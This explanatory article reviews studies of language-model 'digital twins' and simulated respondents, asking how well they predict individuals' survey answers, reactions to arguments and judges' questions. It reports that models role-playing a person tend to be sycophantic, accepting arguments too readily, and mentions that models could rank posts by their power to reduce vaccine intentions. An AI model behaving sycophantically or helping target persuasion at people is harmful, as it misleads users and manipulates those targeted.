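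The most likely cause is how closely the test questions resembled the information the twins were given. Park and colleagues' survey twins had to predict answers to one part of the General Social Survey from the rest of it. For the question of whether sex before marriage is wrong, for instance, the prompt already included the participant's view of sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 54.8% of the answers to be predicted as stated or implied by the person's other answers. The Columbia twins were given responses to personality scales and reasoning puzzles, and had to predict answers to questions about surcharges, news articles and luxury goods.

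Both teams ran a check that supports this explanation. They trained conventional statistical models, without a language model, on other participants' answers to the question being predicted. On the General Social Survey, such a model reached 72.6%, almost the same as the best-informed twins. On the Columbia outcomes, even a model trained on 650 people's answers had an average correlation below 0.29. The Columbia twins were given nobody's answers to the new questions, yet their correlation was about the same as that of a conventional model trained on 180 people. They seem to have used much of the information in the record, but the record contained little that was relevant to the new questions.

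The difference between interviews and surveys probably matters less. Park and colleagues' interview twins and survey twins were both 69% accurate, so the Columbia team's use of questionnaires is unlikely to have limited its twins' accuracy.

Each team has a reasonable case. The Columbia researchers objected that the data behind the 85% figure weren't public, and that a well-known survey might overlap with a model's training data. In the preprint of *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, they added that nobody could fully evaluate the result without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. They concluded that twins are not yet "ready for primetime" and that users risk acting on "an illusion of personalization".

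Park and colleagues have since answered much of this. They removed the overlapping questions, published their code and opened the survey data to academic researchers, but kept the interviews private because participants talked about their lives in them. The participants' own answers weren't public when the models were trained, so leakage could have taught a model how Americans usually answer the survey, but not how these participants did. In a further check on 59 participants, they discarded the 80 questions whose answers a transcript was most likely to contain word for word. The interview twins still had a normalised accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for demographic twins.

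Park and colleagues also tested their twins for the Columbia distortions. Demographic twins agreed with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. For twins with interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%, so these twins resembled their own person more than a generic respondent. They also showed almost no political lean, and the accuracy gap between education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. But the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 points to 3.9, and hyper-rationality in the money games remained. These results don't overturn the Columbia team's, which came from twins that already had 500 answers to draw on. Park and colleagues reproduced the distortions mainly in twins with very little information, then reduced them on a survey closely related to the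 material in the prompt.

Park and four coauthors have financial ties to companies that sell simulations of populations. Park and two of the coauthors co-founded Simile, a third holds equity in it, and the fourth co-founded Prior Foundry. The researchers say that the design, data collection and first analyses came before either company existed, but the revisions came afterwards. They preregistered their main measures, but not the combined twins, the fine-tuned model or the tests for distortion. Their conclusion is more cautious than Simile's marketing. They write that their findings don't establish that simulated observations can, or should, replace human ones.

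The two studies together suggest that a twin is useful for rehearsal when its record covers matters close to the question, as it would for a legislator who has voted on ten similar bills. They also suggest that a twin is only slightly better than a generic simulation when its record doesn't cover such matters, as with a director facing an unprecedented offer.

### What newer models changed

The Columbia researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini (including Gemini-3 Pro, according to the preprint), as well as a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. None of these, even the newer models, beat plain GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero, which had a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Centaur, a model trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments, did worse than the GPT models, perhaps because it is built on an older version of Llama.

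Those models are now well behind the frontier, and Park and colleagues offer a more recent comparison. Their interview twins had a normalised accuracy of 0.85 with GPT-4o in 2024 and about 0.87 with Claude Opus 5.5. The later figure comes from the stricter list of questions, so the real improvement may be larger than two points, but it isn't dramatic.

The newer model, Opus 5.5, also made different errors from GPT-4o. When the models had only demographic facts, GPT-4o's simulated participants varied nearly as much as the real ones, while Opus 5.5's had only 70% of the real spread. Interviews and survey answers raised that to 87%. They also corrected more of the error in average answers for Opus 5.5 than for GPT-4o.

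Anyone can run the 164 Columbia outcomes on a current model because the team has published its data and code. But with the participants' records and their answers to the new questions online, a later model may have been trained on them, and a higher score would then be partly due to leakage.

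## How much do the simulations know about the individual?

If most people give much the same answer to a question, a simulation can predict a person's answer well without any information about that person. Nearly every company director will agree that a firm should keep accurate accounts, so a simulated director who always agrees will almost always be right. You therefore can't tell from a high accuracy score alone whether it came from information about the person or about people in general.

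The Columbia researchers' example of two people who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale shows the difference. Suppose the two are directors rating a proposed merger. One simulation predicts their average, 3, for both, and another predicts 3 and 5, so both simulations have an average error of one point. Subtracting one point from each of the second simulation's predictions makes them exactly right. Shifting both predictions by the same amount can't correct the first simulation, which would lead a user to choose the same strategy for both directors.

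### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, turn this idea into a measurement. They start with the item mean, which is the average human answer to one question, and treat the rest of the answer as personal:

answer = item mean + personal deviation

The two directors deviate from the mean by −1 and +1. The first simulation predicts deviations of 0 and 0, and the second predicts 0 and +2. Ahn and colleagues then split the deviation itself:

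deviation = person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is someone's general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people. The person-by-item signal is how much their answer to a particular question consistently differs from the average, beyond that tendency. Noise is whatever changes when the same person answers the same question again.

A third director might rate the merger at 6, three points above the average. She rates most proposals half a point higher than her colleagues do, so 0.5 points of her deviation are person signal. Another 1.5 points are person-by-item signal, perhaps because she used to run the company being bought. The remaining point is noise, because she had just read good quarterly results and would normally have said 5. Someone preparing to pitch the merger to her would most like to know about the person-by-item signal.

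Separating stable signal from noise requires people who have answered the same question twice. Ahn and colleagues found them in Twin-2K-500, where 2,057 people had answered a set of 49 suitable questions on two occasions about four weeks apart. (Some of the questions came from experiments, so each person answered 37 of them.) The researchers measured how much each part contributed to the variance of the deviations, a measure of how widely they spread:

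| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two signals add up to 61.2%, the most that any simulation could explain. The dataset's own twins, which run on GPT-4.1-mini, explained 5.28%, or about 9% of that maximum. The 5.28% is the squared correlation between the real and predicted deviations across all person-question pairs.

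Using hundreds of each participant's answers to other questions, the twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. A participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal.

### The typical answer as a competitor

Ahn and colleagues also compared the models with an item-mean baseline, which predicts that each person will give the average answer of the other participants, using no information about that person. The baseline beat the model in all four datasets they examined.

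| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | Deviation variance the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Columbia studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but each dataset has its own scoring rule, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The last column sometimes covers fewer questions than the others because it includes only questions with answers on an ordered scale.

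The baseline arguably has an unfair advantage because it uses other people's answers to the question being predicted, which nobody has for a new question. Jia and colleagues left such baselines out of their Dutch study for this reason. A model that can estimate an average without asking anyone is useful in itself, and across the Columbia questions the model's averages correlated at 0.77 with the human averages. But that ability would be more useful to a pollster than to someone who wants to simulate one particular director.

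The model could also do worse than the baseline because its averages are wrong, even though its predictions contain real information about individuals, like those of the simulation that predicted 3 and 5. Ahn and colleagues checked this by measuring each prediction against the model's own average for the question, which removes any constant error. In the Columbia data, this raised the share of variance explained only from 4.44% to 5.70%.

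That small share does reflect information about the individual. When the researchers randomly reassigned the Columbia twins' predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the share never exceeded 0.036%, compared with 4.44% with the original matching.

The same gap appears in experiments. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared people with their Twin-2K-500 twins in 12 classic studies of judgement. One tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The average effect was fairly similar in the two groups, at 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins. But the correlation between people's and twins' departures from their group's average was 0.003, so the twins contained almost no information about who was more or less susceptible to framing. The median correlation across the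 studies was 0.028. The highest, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins missed the average effect altogether, so matching the average effect and telling people apart are separate abilities.

Few researchers have tested for the second ability. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply simulated respondents and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported an item-mean baseline. One of them was the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' paper. The November 2026 version includes a similar baseline, the sample's most common answer, and the best-informed twins clearly beat it.

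### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

Giving the model more information about a person improves its predictions, but from a very low baseline. In the Columbia data, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record of earlier survey answers.

Choosing the right evidence about a person may matter more than having more of it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which of a person's survey answers bear on a task, and in which direction, and uses them to build a compact persona. On a pricing task with new respondents and new products, none of the models given the full record did detectably better than these personas. This has been shown only for pricing, and a builder would need a task on which many people's choices are already known.

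The newer models that failed to beat GPT-4.1 in the Columbia study explained between 2.19% (GPT-5) and 3.44% (DeepSeek) of the variance, compared with 3.05% for GPT-4.1 at its default temperature. Wang and colleagues tested the more recent GPT-5.4 on a survey of how Democrats and Republicans see each other. Its error in the average results was about half that of GPT-4.1-mini (23.3 points, down from 44.8), but the correlation for individuals rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. If later models follow the same pattern, their predictions of average opinion will improve much faster than their predictions of what one person thinks.

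Fine-tuning can make a simulation capture less about the individual. When the Columbia researchers trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the simulated people looked more realistically varied. But the person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.3% of the variance in deviations to 1.7%, so much of the added variety evidently had little to do with how the real people differed. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned model's recovery fell from 5.7% to 0.5%.

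Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did improve, but it had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. Ahn and colleagues found a similar dependence in a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. That model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations on those experiments but only 0.73% on 40 new ones, less than the 1.77% explained by an untuned GPT-4o-mini.

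The training material also matters. A model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned with only demographic facts about each person reached 62.2% on the General Social Survey, while the one trained with interviews and survey answers reached 75.2%.

### How much was in the record?

A twin might fail because the record lacks the relevant information or because the model doesn't use it. Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression to estimate how much of this information the records contained. This conventional statistical method predicts an answer from a weighted sum of facts while keeping the weights small. The regression explained 9.00% of the variance in deviations in the Columbia data and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did.

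The comparison is unequal, as Ahn and colleagues point out. The regression was trained on other participants' answers to each target question, so it could capture, for example, whether conscientious people object more to surcharges. The language model had to guess such relationships. Park and colleagues' conventional model became more accurate as it was trained on more answers of this kind. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey was 57.6% with 25 people's answers to each question and 66.9% with 100, and reached its full 72.6% with 841.

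Even with that help, the regression explained only a quarter of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500. Most of the rest is probably missing from the records, although a method that only adds up weighted facts won't capture some patterns. A better model could infer more from a director's file, but it couldn't recover an opinion that the file contains no evidence of.

### The exception for policy questions

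The twins did much better on the ten of the 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that asked whether participants supported particular policies. On these, the twins' predictions captured person-by-item signal worth 13.4% of the variance in deviations, roughly a quarter of the 55.7% available. On another ten questions, which asked participants to estimate how much of the public supported each policy, the predictions captured 1.5% of the variance, out of 33.9% available. On the remaining 29 questions, they captured 0.4% out of 49.7%.

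The election survey shows a similar split. GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variation in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 5% in political interest and 0.05% in patriotism. People's political views tend to be correlated, so their party and ideology are good predictors of their position on a tax or a border policy. Ahn and colleagues caution that their comparison can't show whether the records for the other questions lacked information or the model failed to use it. The policy questions also used a different answer scale from the public support questions.

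Wang and colleagues chose the survey of Democrats and Republicans because party should matter there. GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.22, well above the median of 0.028 in the earlier experiments. The researchers calculated it within each party, so the model could not raise it just by using each person's party. The correlation is still low and would explain about 5% of the variation.

None of these studies tested officials, so what follows is inference. A legislator with a long record of votes and speeches resembles the favourable case, because much of that record concerns policy and the questions put to the simulation often will too. A simulation of her should recover more about her than a simulation of a company director would about the director.

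But a simulation that has every member vote with the party could score very well without any information about her. A lobbyist already knows the party line and wants to know where she departs from it. Her vote may also depend on what she thinks her constituents want, which resembles the questions about public support, where the twins recovered very little.

### Low error on a personality test

In a November 2026 study by Di Cursi and colleagues, models filled in a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users. The study is a second test of whether low error shows knowledge of the individual. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 missed by an average of 0.50 points when it answered one question at a time. Random draws from the scores of a large internet sample missed by 0.68, so GPT-4 seems to have learned something from the users' posts.

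But Gemma and Llama missed by only 0.47 when given no posts. A model can also beat random draws just by giving everybody a score near the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, a random draw misses by about 41% more on average than guessing the mean, because the draw adds its own variation to the person's.

Di Cursi and colleagues then split the users by their real scores. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the top quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the bottom quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that describes almost everyone as open-minded will be right about most of these users and badly wrong about the rest.

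The posts did help in some cases. They reduced GPT-4's error on openness from 0.58 to 0.50. When the model answered the whole questionnaire at once, the posts reduced Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. Even that large gain may have mostly corrected Llama's poor default guess, because Gemma's error on agreeableness was 0.57 without any of the user's posts.

The sample is small, so the exact errors matter less than the pattern. Simulations can be accurate on average and still make large errors about unusual people, who are often the ones worth rehearsing for. A board's lone dissenter, for example, is harder to prepare for than a director who usually agrees with the others.

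### What to ask about an accuracy claim

Simile's figure of 85% to 99% means little without the score from always guessing the typical answer to the same questions. A seller should report that baseline and the score of a simulation given only demographic facts. If the full simulation scores barely higher than either one, the buyer is paying for personal data that adds almost nothing.

The seller should also report the correlation across people for each question separately, to show that the simulation distinguishes between individuals. An easy additional test is to swap the predictions at random between people. If they score about as well after the swap, they contain little information about individuals. Another test, from Park and colleagues, looks only at cases where a twin's answer differs from that of a simulation with no information about the person. Their twins with interviews and survey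 answers matched the participant in 67% of those cases, while the generic answer was right in at most 25%. A buyer should ask for the results on people with unusual views as well as the overall average.

Simulations should be tested on new questions. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and has an interest in this result. Still, a seller of simulations can easily answer the criticism by predicting the results of a survey before anyone has run it.

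Buyers who care about someone's views on several matters at once should ask whether the simulated answers fit together. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models simulate Americans from demographic facts and compared whole sets of 100 answers. They took the 95th percentile of real people's distances to the nearest simulated person and divided it by the 95th percentile of their distances to the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means that the simulated people cover the real population as well as a second human sample would. On one survey, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A program that drew each answer independently from the real distribution for that question did better, at 1.16. Some stronger models matched or beat that program, but none beat a statistical model that also reproduced how pairs of answers go together.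 Both the program and the statistical model had access to the real answers, as the item-mean baseline does. The simulations represented groups, not named people, but they show that a seller can match the results for every question without producing realistic individuals.

Finally, the test should match the intended use. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) sets out eleven tests and advises users to choose those relevant to their planned analysis. In its example, an electricity supplier wants to know whether a cheaper night tariff will persuade households to charge their cars later. A simulation might predict the average willingness to switch correctly while confusing the effect of the price with that of having a charger at home. The supplier would then cut its prices for people who cannot charge at home. Someone rehearsing an argument has the same problem, because a simulation that correctly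 predicts an official's current opinion may still be wrong about what would change it.

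## Can a simulation predict how someone will react to a new argument?

Someone who wants to influence an official needs to know more than her current opinion. They need to know what she would say after hearing a particular argument, and what she would say at the same moment if she hadn't heard it. The difference is the argument's effect on her:

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Here Y(1) is her answer with the argument and Y(0) is her answer without it. Suppose she rates a proposed rule at 4 out of 10 on Monday, hears an argument for it on Wednesday, reads about an accident on Thursday and rates the rule at 6 on Friday. The accident alone would have raised her rating to 5, so Y(1) is 6, Y(0) is 5 and the argument's effect is one point, even though her rating rose by two.

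Nobody can observe that effect directly, because that would require knowing what she would have thought on Friday if she had read about the accident but not heard the argument. The usual substitute is to ask her before and after she hears the argument, but people also change their answers when nobody has tried to persuade them, as Park and colleagues' participants did on their retest.

Average effects are easier to measure than individual ones. If researchers choose at random who hears an argument, the difference in average answers between people who heard it and people who didn't estimates its average effect. But individual reactions can differ widely from that average. An argument that raises half the audience's support by 20 points and lowers the other half's by 10 has an average effect of +5. A simulation that predicts a 5-point rise for everyone gets the average right, but it is off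 by 15 points for each person and gets the direction wrong for half of them.

A simulation, unlike a real person, can be reset, so a user can run it once with the argument and once without. The difference between the two ratings estimates the argument's effect. If the simulation always rates the rule one point too high, that error cancels out, but errors that affect only one run don't. If each rating is typically off by one point and the two errors are unrelated, the difference will typically be off by about 1.4 points (√2), which is more than the whole effect in the example above.

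Researchers can check the simulations' predictions against average effects in groups, but not against the true effect on one person. They could rank 1,000 people by how much the argument shifted their simulations, split the ranking in half, and randomly choose who in each half hears the argument. If the argument has a larger average effect on the half whose simulations shifted more, the simulations contain some information about who is persuadable. The main studies of individual reactions use weaker tests.

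### Present beliefs and reactions in HugAgent

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of both current beliefs and reactions on the same people. They recruited more than 120 participants online and kept the 54 who passed quality checks, which excluded, for example, people who kept repeating themselves or mostly questioned the task. The topics were universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (whether a city should allow bigger apartment buildings).

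Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings in response to new situations described in the questionnaire. In one, the city has allowed more apartments and rents have fallen by 10–15%. In another, the authorities keep camera footage for only two days and check it only after a problem. A chatbot also interviewed the participants about each topic, and the researchers put 8 to 20 questions and answers from the interviews in the model's prompt.

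The benchmark contains 1,742 test items. In 356 of them, the model has to infer a current belief, such as whether the participant thinks more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. In the other 1,386, it has to predict the participant's ratings in a new situation.

| Source of the prediction | Present beliefs | Reactions to new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 51.9% | 43.1% |
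| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with someone else's interview | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best system tested | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The best system closed 62% of the gap between the most common answer and the participants' own consistency on present beliefs, but only 38% on reactions. The last row comes from only 13 people, so sampling error might explain the system's shortfall from the participants on present beliefs, but the shortfall on reactions is too large for that.

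The scoring for reactions is also lenient. Li and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it falls within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale. If a participant moves from 5 to 7, a model that predicts no movement still gets full credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate system under this rule, at 68.6%. When the researchers required exact matches, its accuracy fell to 27.4%, and no system exceeded 36%.

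GPT-4o used information about the individual, since its predictions were no better with another participant's interview than with demographic facts. But most of the benefit of having the participant's own interview disappeared when it covered a different topic. An official's views on healthcare may therefore do little to help a model of this kind predict how she would react to a zoning proposal.

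Longer interviews improved predictions of present beliefs by about five points but made almost no difference to predictions of reactions. In one test on 23 participants, Li and colleagues kept the first seven answers about surveillance and replaced the rest with unrelated exchanges about the weather. Accuracy stayed about the same and sometimes rose slightly. Removing the first seven answers instead greatly reduced accuracy. If this holds for other records, someone with a huge archive of an official's messages may gain less from its size than from finding the few passages relevant to the argument.

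### Will the person move at all?

Li and colleagues also separately tested predictions of whether a participant's support would change and, if so, in which direction. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about the direction 89% of the time but right about whether a change would occur only 49% of the time, which is about chance. The figures for the participants' own retest were 97% and 80%. The models tended to predict no change when the participant's view did change. Qwen2.5-32B was right about whether a change would occur only 33% of the time, which is worse than chance.

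The near-chance results come mainly from healthcare, though Llama 3.3 reached 68% even there. On surveillance and zoning, the models correctly predicted whether a change would occur in roughly 53% to 71% of cases, while the retest scored 90% on surveillance and 80% on zoning. These scores also seem to rest on few cases. The published percentages are consistent with about 47 cases for healthcare, 24 for surveillance and 21 for zoning, so one case could shift a score by two to five points.

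The high scores for direction are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues calculated them only for cases in which both the participant's rating and the model's prediction changed, and many of the situations push in an obvious direction. Few people would oppose new apartments more strongly because their rent had fallen. The paper's combined measure nevertheless gives direction most of the weight:

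directional accuracy = 0.3 × (accuracy on whether a change occurs) + 0.7 × (accuracy on its direction)

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 81% on this measure for healthcare, but it correctly predicted whether a change would occur only 38% of the time. Someone rehearsing a pitch usually knows in which direction the argument would shift an official's view. They want to know whether it will change this particular official's view at all, which the models predicted least well.

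### Predicting average effects

Models do much better at predicting how a message affects people on average. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) examined 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 answered as a representative range of Americans under each condition, and the differences between its average answers were the predicted effects. These correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

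The study has since appeared in Nature with a slightly different set of effects. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, so on average the simulated Americans reacted too strongly. That doesn't matter much to a user who only wants to know which of two messages works better, but it matters to one deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

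Leakage probably doesn't explain the result, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation was lower in a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies that each tested many treatments against the same outcome, but it still matched the correlation for pooled expert forecasts. Predicting the results of a megastudy is closer to choosing among drafts of one message than predicting results across 70 unrelated experiments, where a model can score well partly by predicting that people are easier to move on some topics than on others.

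The ability to predict how people will react to a message is already useful for mass persuasion. The Nature study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that it is not enough to stop a model from writing such posts, because it might still rank existing ones by their likely effect.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tried to predict the results of field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life rather than what they say in a survey. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that their method was about 78% accurate, with worse results for studies of gender and for non-Western settings. However, most published treatments may well have worked, in which case a model that always predicted success would also score highly.

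Predicting how a particular person will react, rather than how people react on average, requires predicting interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor. For example, an argument about cost might persuade conservatives but not liberals. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Anyone who tailors an argument to one person is relying on interactions, often far more specific ones than psychologists usually test.

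Fine-tuning can improve predictions about groups. In 2025, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). On studies not used in training, their strongest model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of human answers. But the fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues examined did poorly at predicting individuals.

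Researchers who use these methods tend to recommend them for averages and alongside real data. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) consider language models well suited to predicting averages, norms and treatment effects, but less suited to predicting specific behaviour that depends on context. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) judge simulated respondents unreliable as replacements for people and study ways to use model predictions alongside human answers. Someone secretly preparing to approach one director has no human answers to use alongside the simulation's.

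### Real and simulated listeners hearing the same argument

Few studies directly compare simulated reactions to arguments with real ones. The most useful is *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), which uses data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a delta symbol. The researchers paired each of 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models then played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view.

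Half the replies had succeeded, so chance accuracy was 50%. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, and GPT-5.5 was the most accurate. Chen and colleagues report these results as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa here equals 2 × accuracy − 1 and ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Whether the simulated posters gave in too easily depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, while GLM-4.7 accepted about a third. GPT-5.5 also tended to accept too many. The wording of the task mattered as much as the model. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight became too resistant, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell to 20%. Chen and colleagues suggest that role-play triggers sycophancy, because the model faces the argument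 directly and tends to accommodate it. A model playing an official in a rehearsal would also face the user's arguments directly.

The models' responses also resembled one another considerably more than any of them resembled the real posters' responses. Testing an argument on several models is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Some of those mistakes concern style. Real posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material, while simulated posters were more likely to do so when it stayed close to the wording of the original post. Confident language helped persuade real posters but had no clear effect on simulated ones. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of the real posters and 24% of the simulated ones, though there were only about 60 such replies. The models gave too much weight to credentials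 and personal experience. Longer replies and replies with links to evidence were more persuasive to both groups.

The comparison has limits that probably make the models look worse than they are. The models saw the post but had no other information about the poster, and a poster who awarded no delta may still have changed their mind slightly. Nobody can measure how consistently the posters themselves would respond to the same reply, because they would already have read it the second time. ChangeMyView's users have also asked to be challenged, which few officials do.

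Richer personal data might help, but there is little evidence that it does. Wang and colleagues' twins were almost useless for predicting who was more susceptible to framing. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, a 2026 study of how people react on social media, reports more positive results, but reacting to a post is not the same as changing one's mind. In the Dutch panel, Jia and colleagues found that personas worked best for questions about stable matters such as family, religion and political values, and worst for questions that depended on lived experience or the details of a situation. A particular person's reaction to a particular argument seems closer to the second group.

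### What a stated answer leaves out

Even if a simulation predicted exactly what an official would say after hearing an argument, its user would still have to predict what she would do.

An official can lose her job for approving a project, but HugAgent's participants lost nothing by saying they would support new apartments if rents fell, and Reddit users lose nothing by awarding a delta. Bickley similarly notes that simulated respondents have no real stake in the issue. Barnett and colleagues had a model score how much various policies would reduce the harms of AI, and caution that the scores reflect harm reduction as the public perceives it, not as it would actually occur. Park and colleagues' twins had trouble even when only a few dollars were at stake.

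Private information limits even a perfect simulation. Suppose a director would accept an offer 80% of the time if she knew of no rival bid, but only 20% of the time if she knew of one. If outsiders think there is a 25% chance that she knows of one, the best prediction they can make from public information is a 65% chance that she accepts (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). The true probability is either 80% or 20%, depending on what she knows. Running the simulation more times would only make the estimate of 65% more precise. To find out which probability is right, outsiders would need to learn whether she knows of a rival bid, which a leaked email could reveal.

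Other people also affect the decision. An official may find an argument convincing and still vote against it because her minister has already promised the opposite, or because she owes a colleague a favour. She can ask her staff to check the argument, hear the other side's reply and find out who paid for the research. She may not decide for weeks, and by then the argument's effect may have faded. The Reddit comparison leaves out much of this process by design, because it counts only deltas that posters gave in direct response to a single reply. This makes it a cleaner test of one argument but a poor guide to a decision made after months of meetings.

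## How well can models imitate judges, legislators, boards and committees?

Well-funded American legal teams have long prepared for appeals by holding moot courts, in which colleagues or retired judges interrupt the advocate with the questions they expect the real judges to ask. Advocates with less money may have to practise alone. A team led from Princeton University tested whether a language model could take the judges' place. They chose the US Supreme Court, for which good transcripts of hearings are available.

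In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave each simulator the facts of a case, the legal question, the hearing so far and the name of the next justice to speak, then had it write what that justice would say. The transcripts covered 62 cases and contained 168 stretches of argument, each of which began with an advocate's opening statement and averaged 89 turns. The main text dates the hearings to the first half of 2024, but the appendix dates them to the 2024–25 term. If the earlier date is right, some of the models may have had the transcripts in their training data.

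Five of the eight simulators were just a model and a prompt. The other three could take up to ten steps before answering, such as searching the case's filings or looking up the justice's past votes. Some prompts also described the justice's philosophy, such as Chief Justice John Roberts's preference for narrow rulings. These descriptions didn't noticeably change how combative the questions were. But GPT-4o wrote more neutral questions for Roberts than for Justice Samuel Alito, in line with earlier research on the two men, so it reproduced at least some personal style.

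To test whether the simulated questions would prepare an advocate, the researchers had GPT-4o list the legal issues raised in 30 stretches of real argument. Each simulator was given only the opening statement and generated three responses for each of the nine justices. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues, but no simulator fully covered more than 41%. In a tax case, for example, one issue was whether certain rulings formally bind the tax authority. A simulated question about whether the taxpayer could appeal such a ruling touched on that issue without fully covering it.

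With 27 attempts, a simulator can raise many issues, and it gets credit for an issue no matter which simulated justice raised it. The coverage score therefore measures how well the whole set of questions prepares an advocate, not how closely any simulated justice resembles the real one. Another weakness is that the simulator with the best coverage ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the same model was used to decide which issues the questions had covered. Human raters put this simulator's questions near the bottom and noticed that it often confused which side the advocate was on.

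The simulators did worst when the advocate behaved outrageously. The researchers rewrote the advocate's latest reply so that it broke courtroom decorum, baited the justice with political talking points or argued for the other side. No simulator objected to more than 40% of the breaches of decorum, or to more than 10% of the other two kinds of reply. A real justice would surely notice an advocate switching sides. Yet on ordinary turns, the simulated questions were more combative than the real ones. Because a simulator can sound hostile and still fail to object to glaring problems, tough questioning in rehearsal doesn't prove that an argument has been seriously tested.

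The study also asked people, none of whom had argued before an appeal court, to choose the more realistic of two responses. Real justices' responses won 41.1% of their comparisons (counting a tie as half a win), while four simulators scored between 49.3% and 55.6%. Higher scores don't necessarily mean accurate imitation. The prompts told the models to probe the argument, whereas real justices sometimes make procedural remarks or ask for background facts, which can look dull beside a pointed legal question. The simulators also kept to one or two types of question, while the justices varied theirs more and sometimes joked or addressed one another.

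Raters judged whether a line sounded like something a justice might say. Checking how closely the simulators imitate a particular justice would require a different test, such as removing the names and seeing whether experts can match the simulated questions to the right justices. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure whether practising with the simulators made anyone a better advocate.

### Legislators' votes

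Predictions of a legislator's vote are easier to score than predictions of a justice's questions, because a predicted vote is either right or wrong, while a justice could reasonably ask any of several questions at a given moment.

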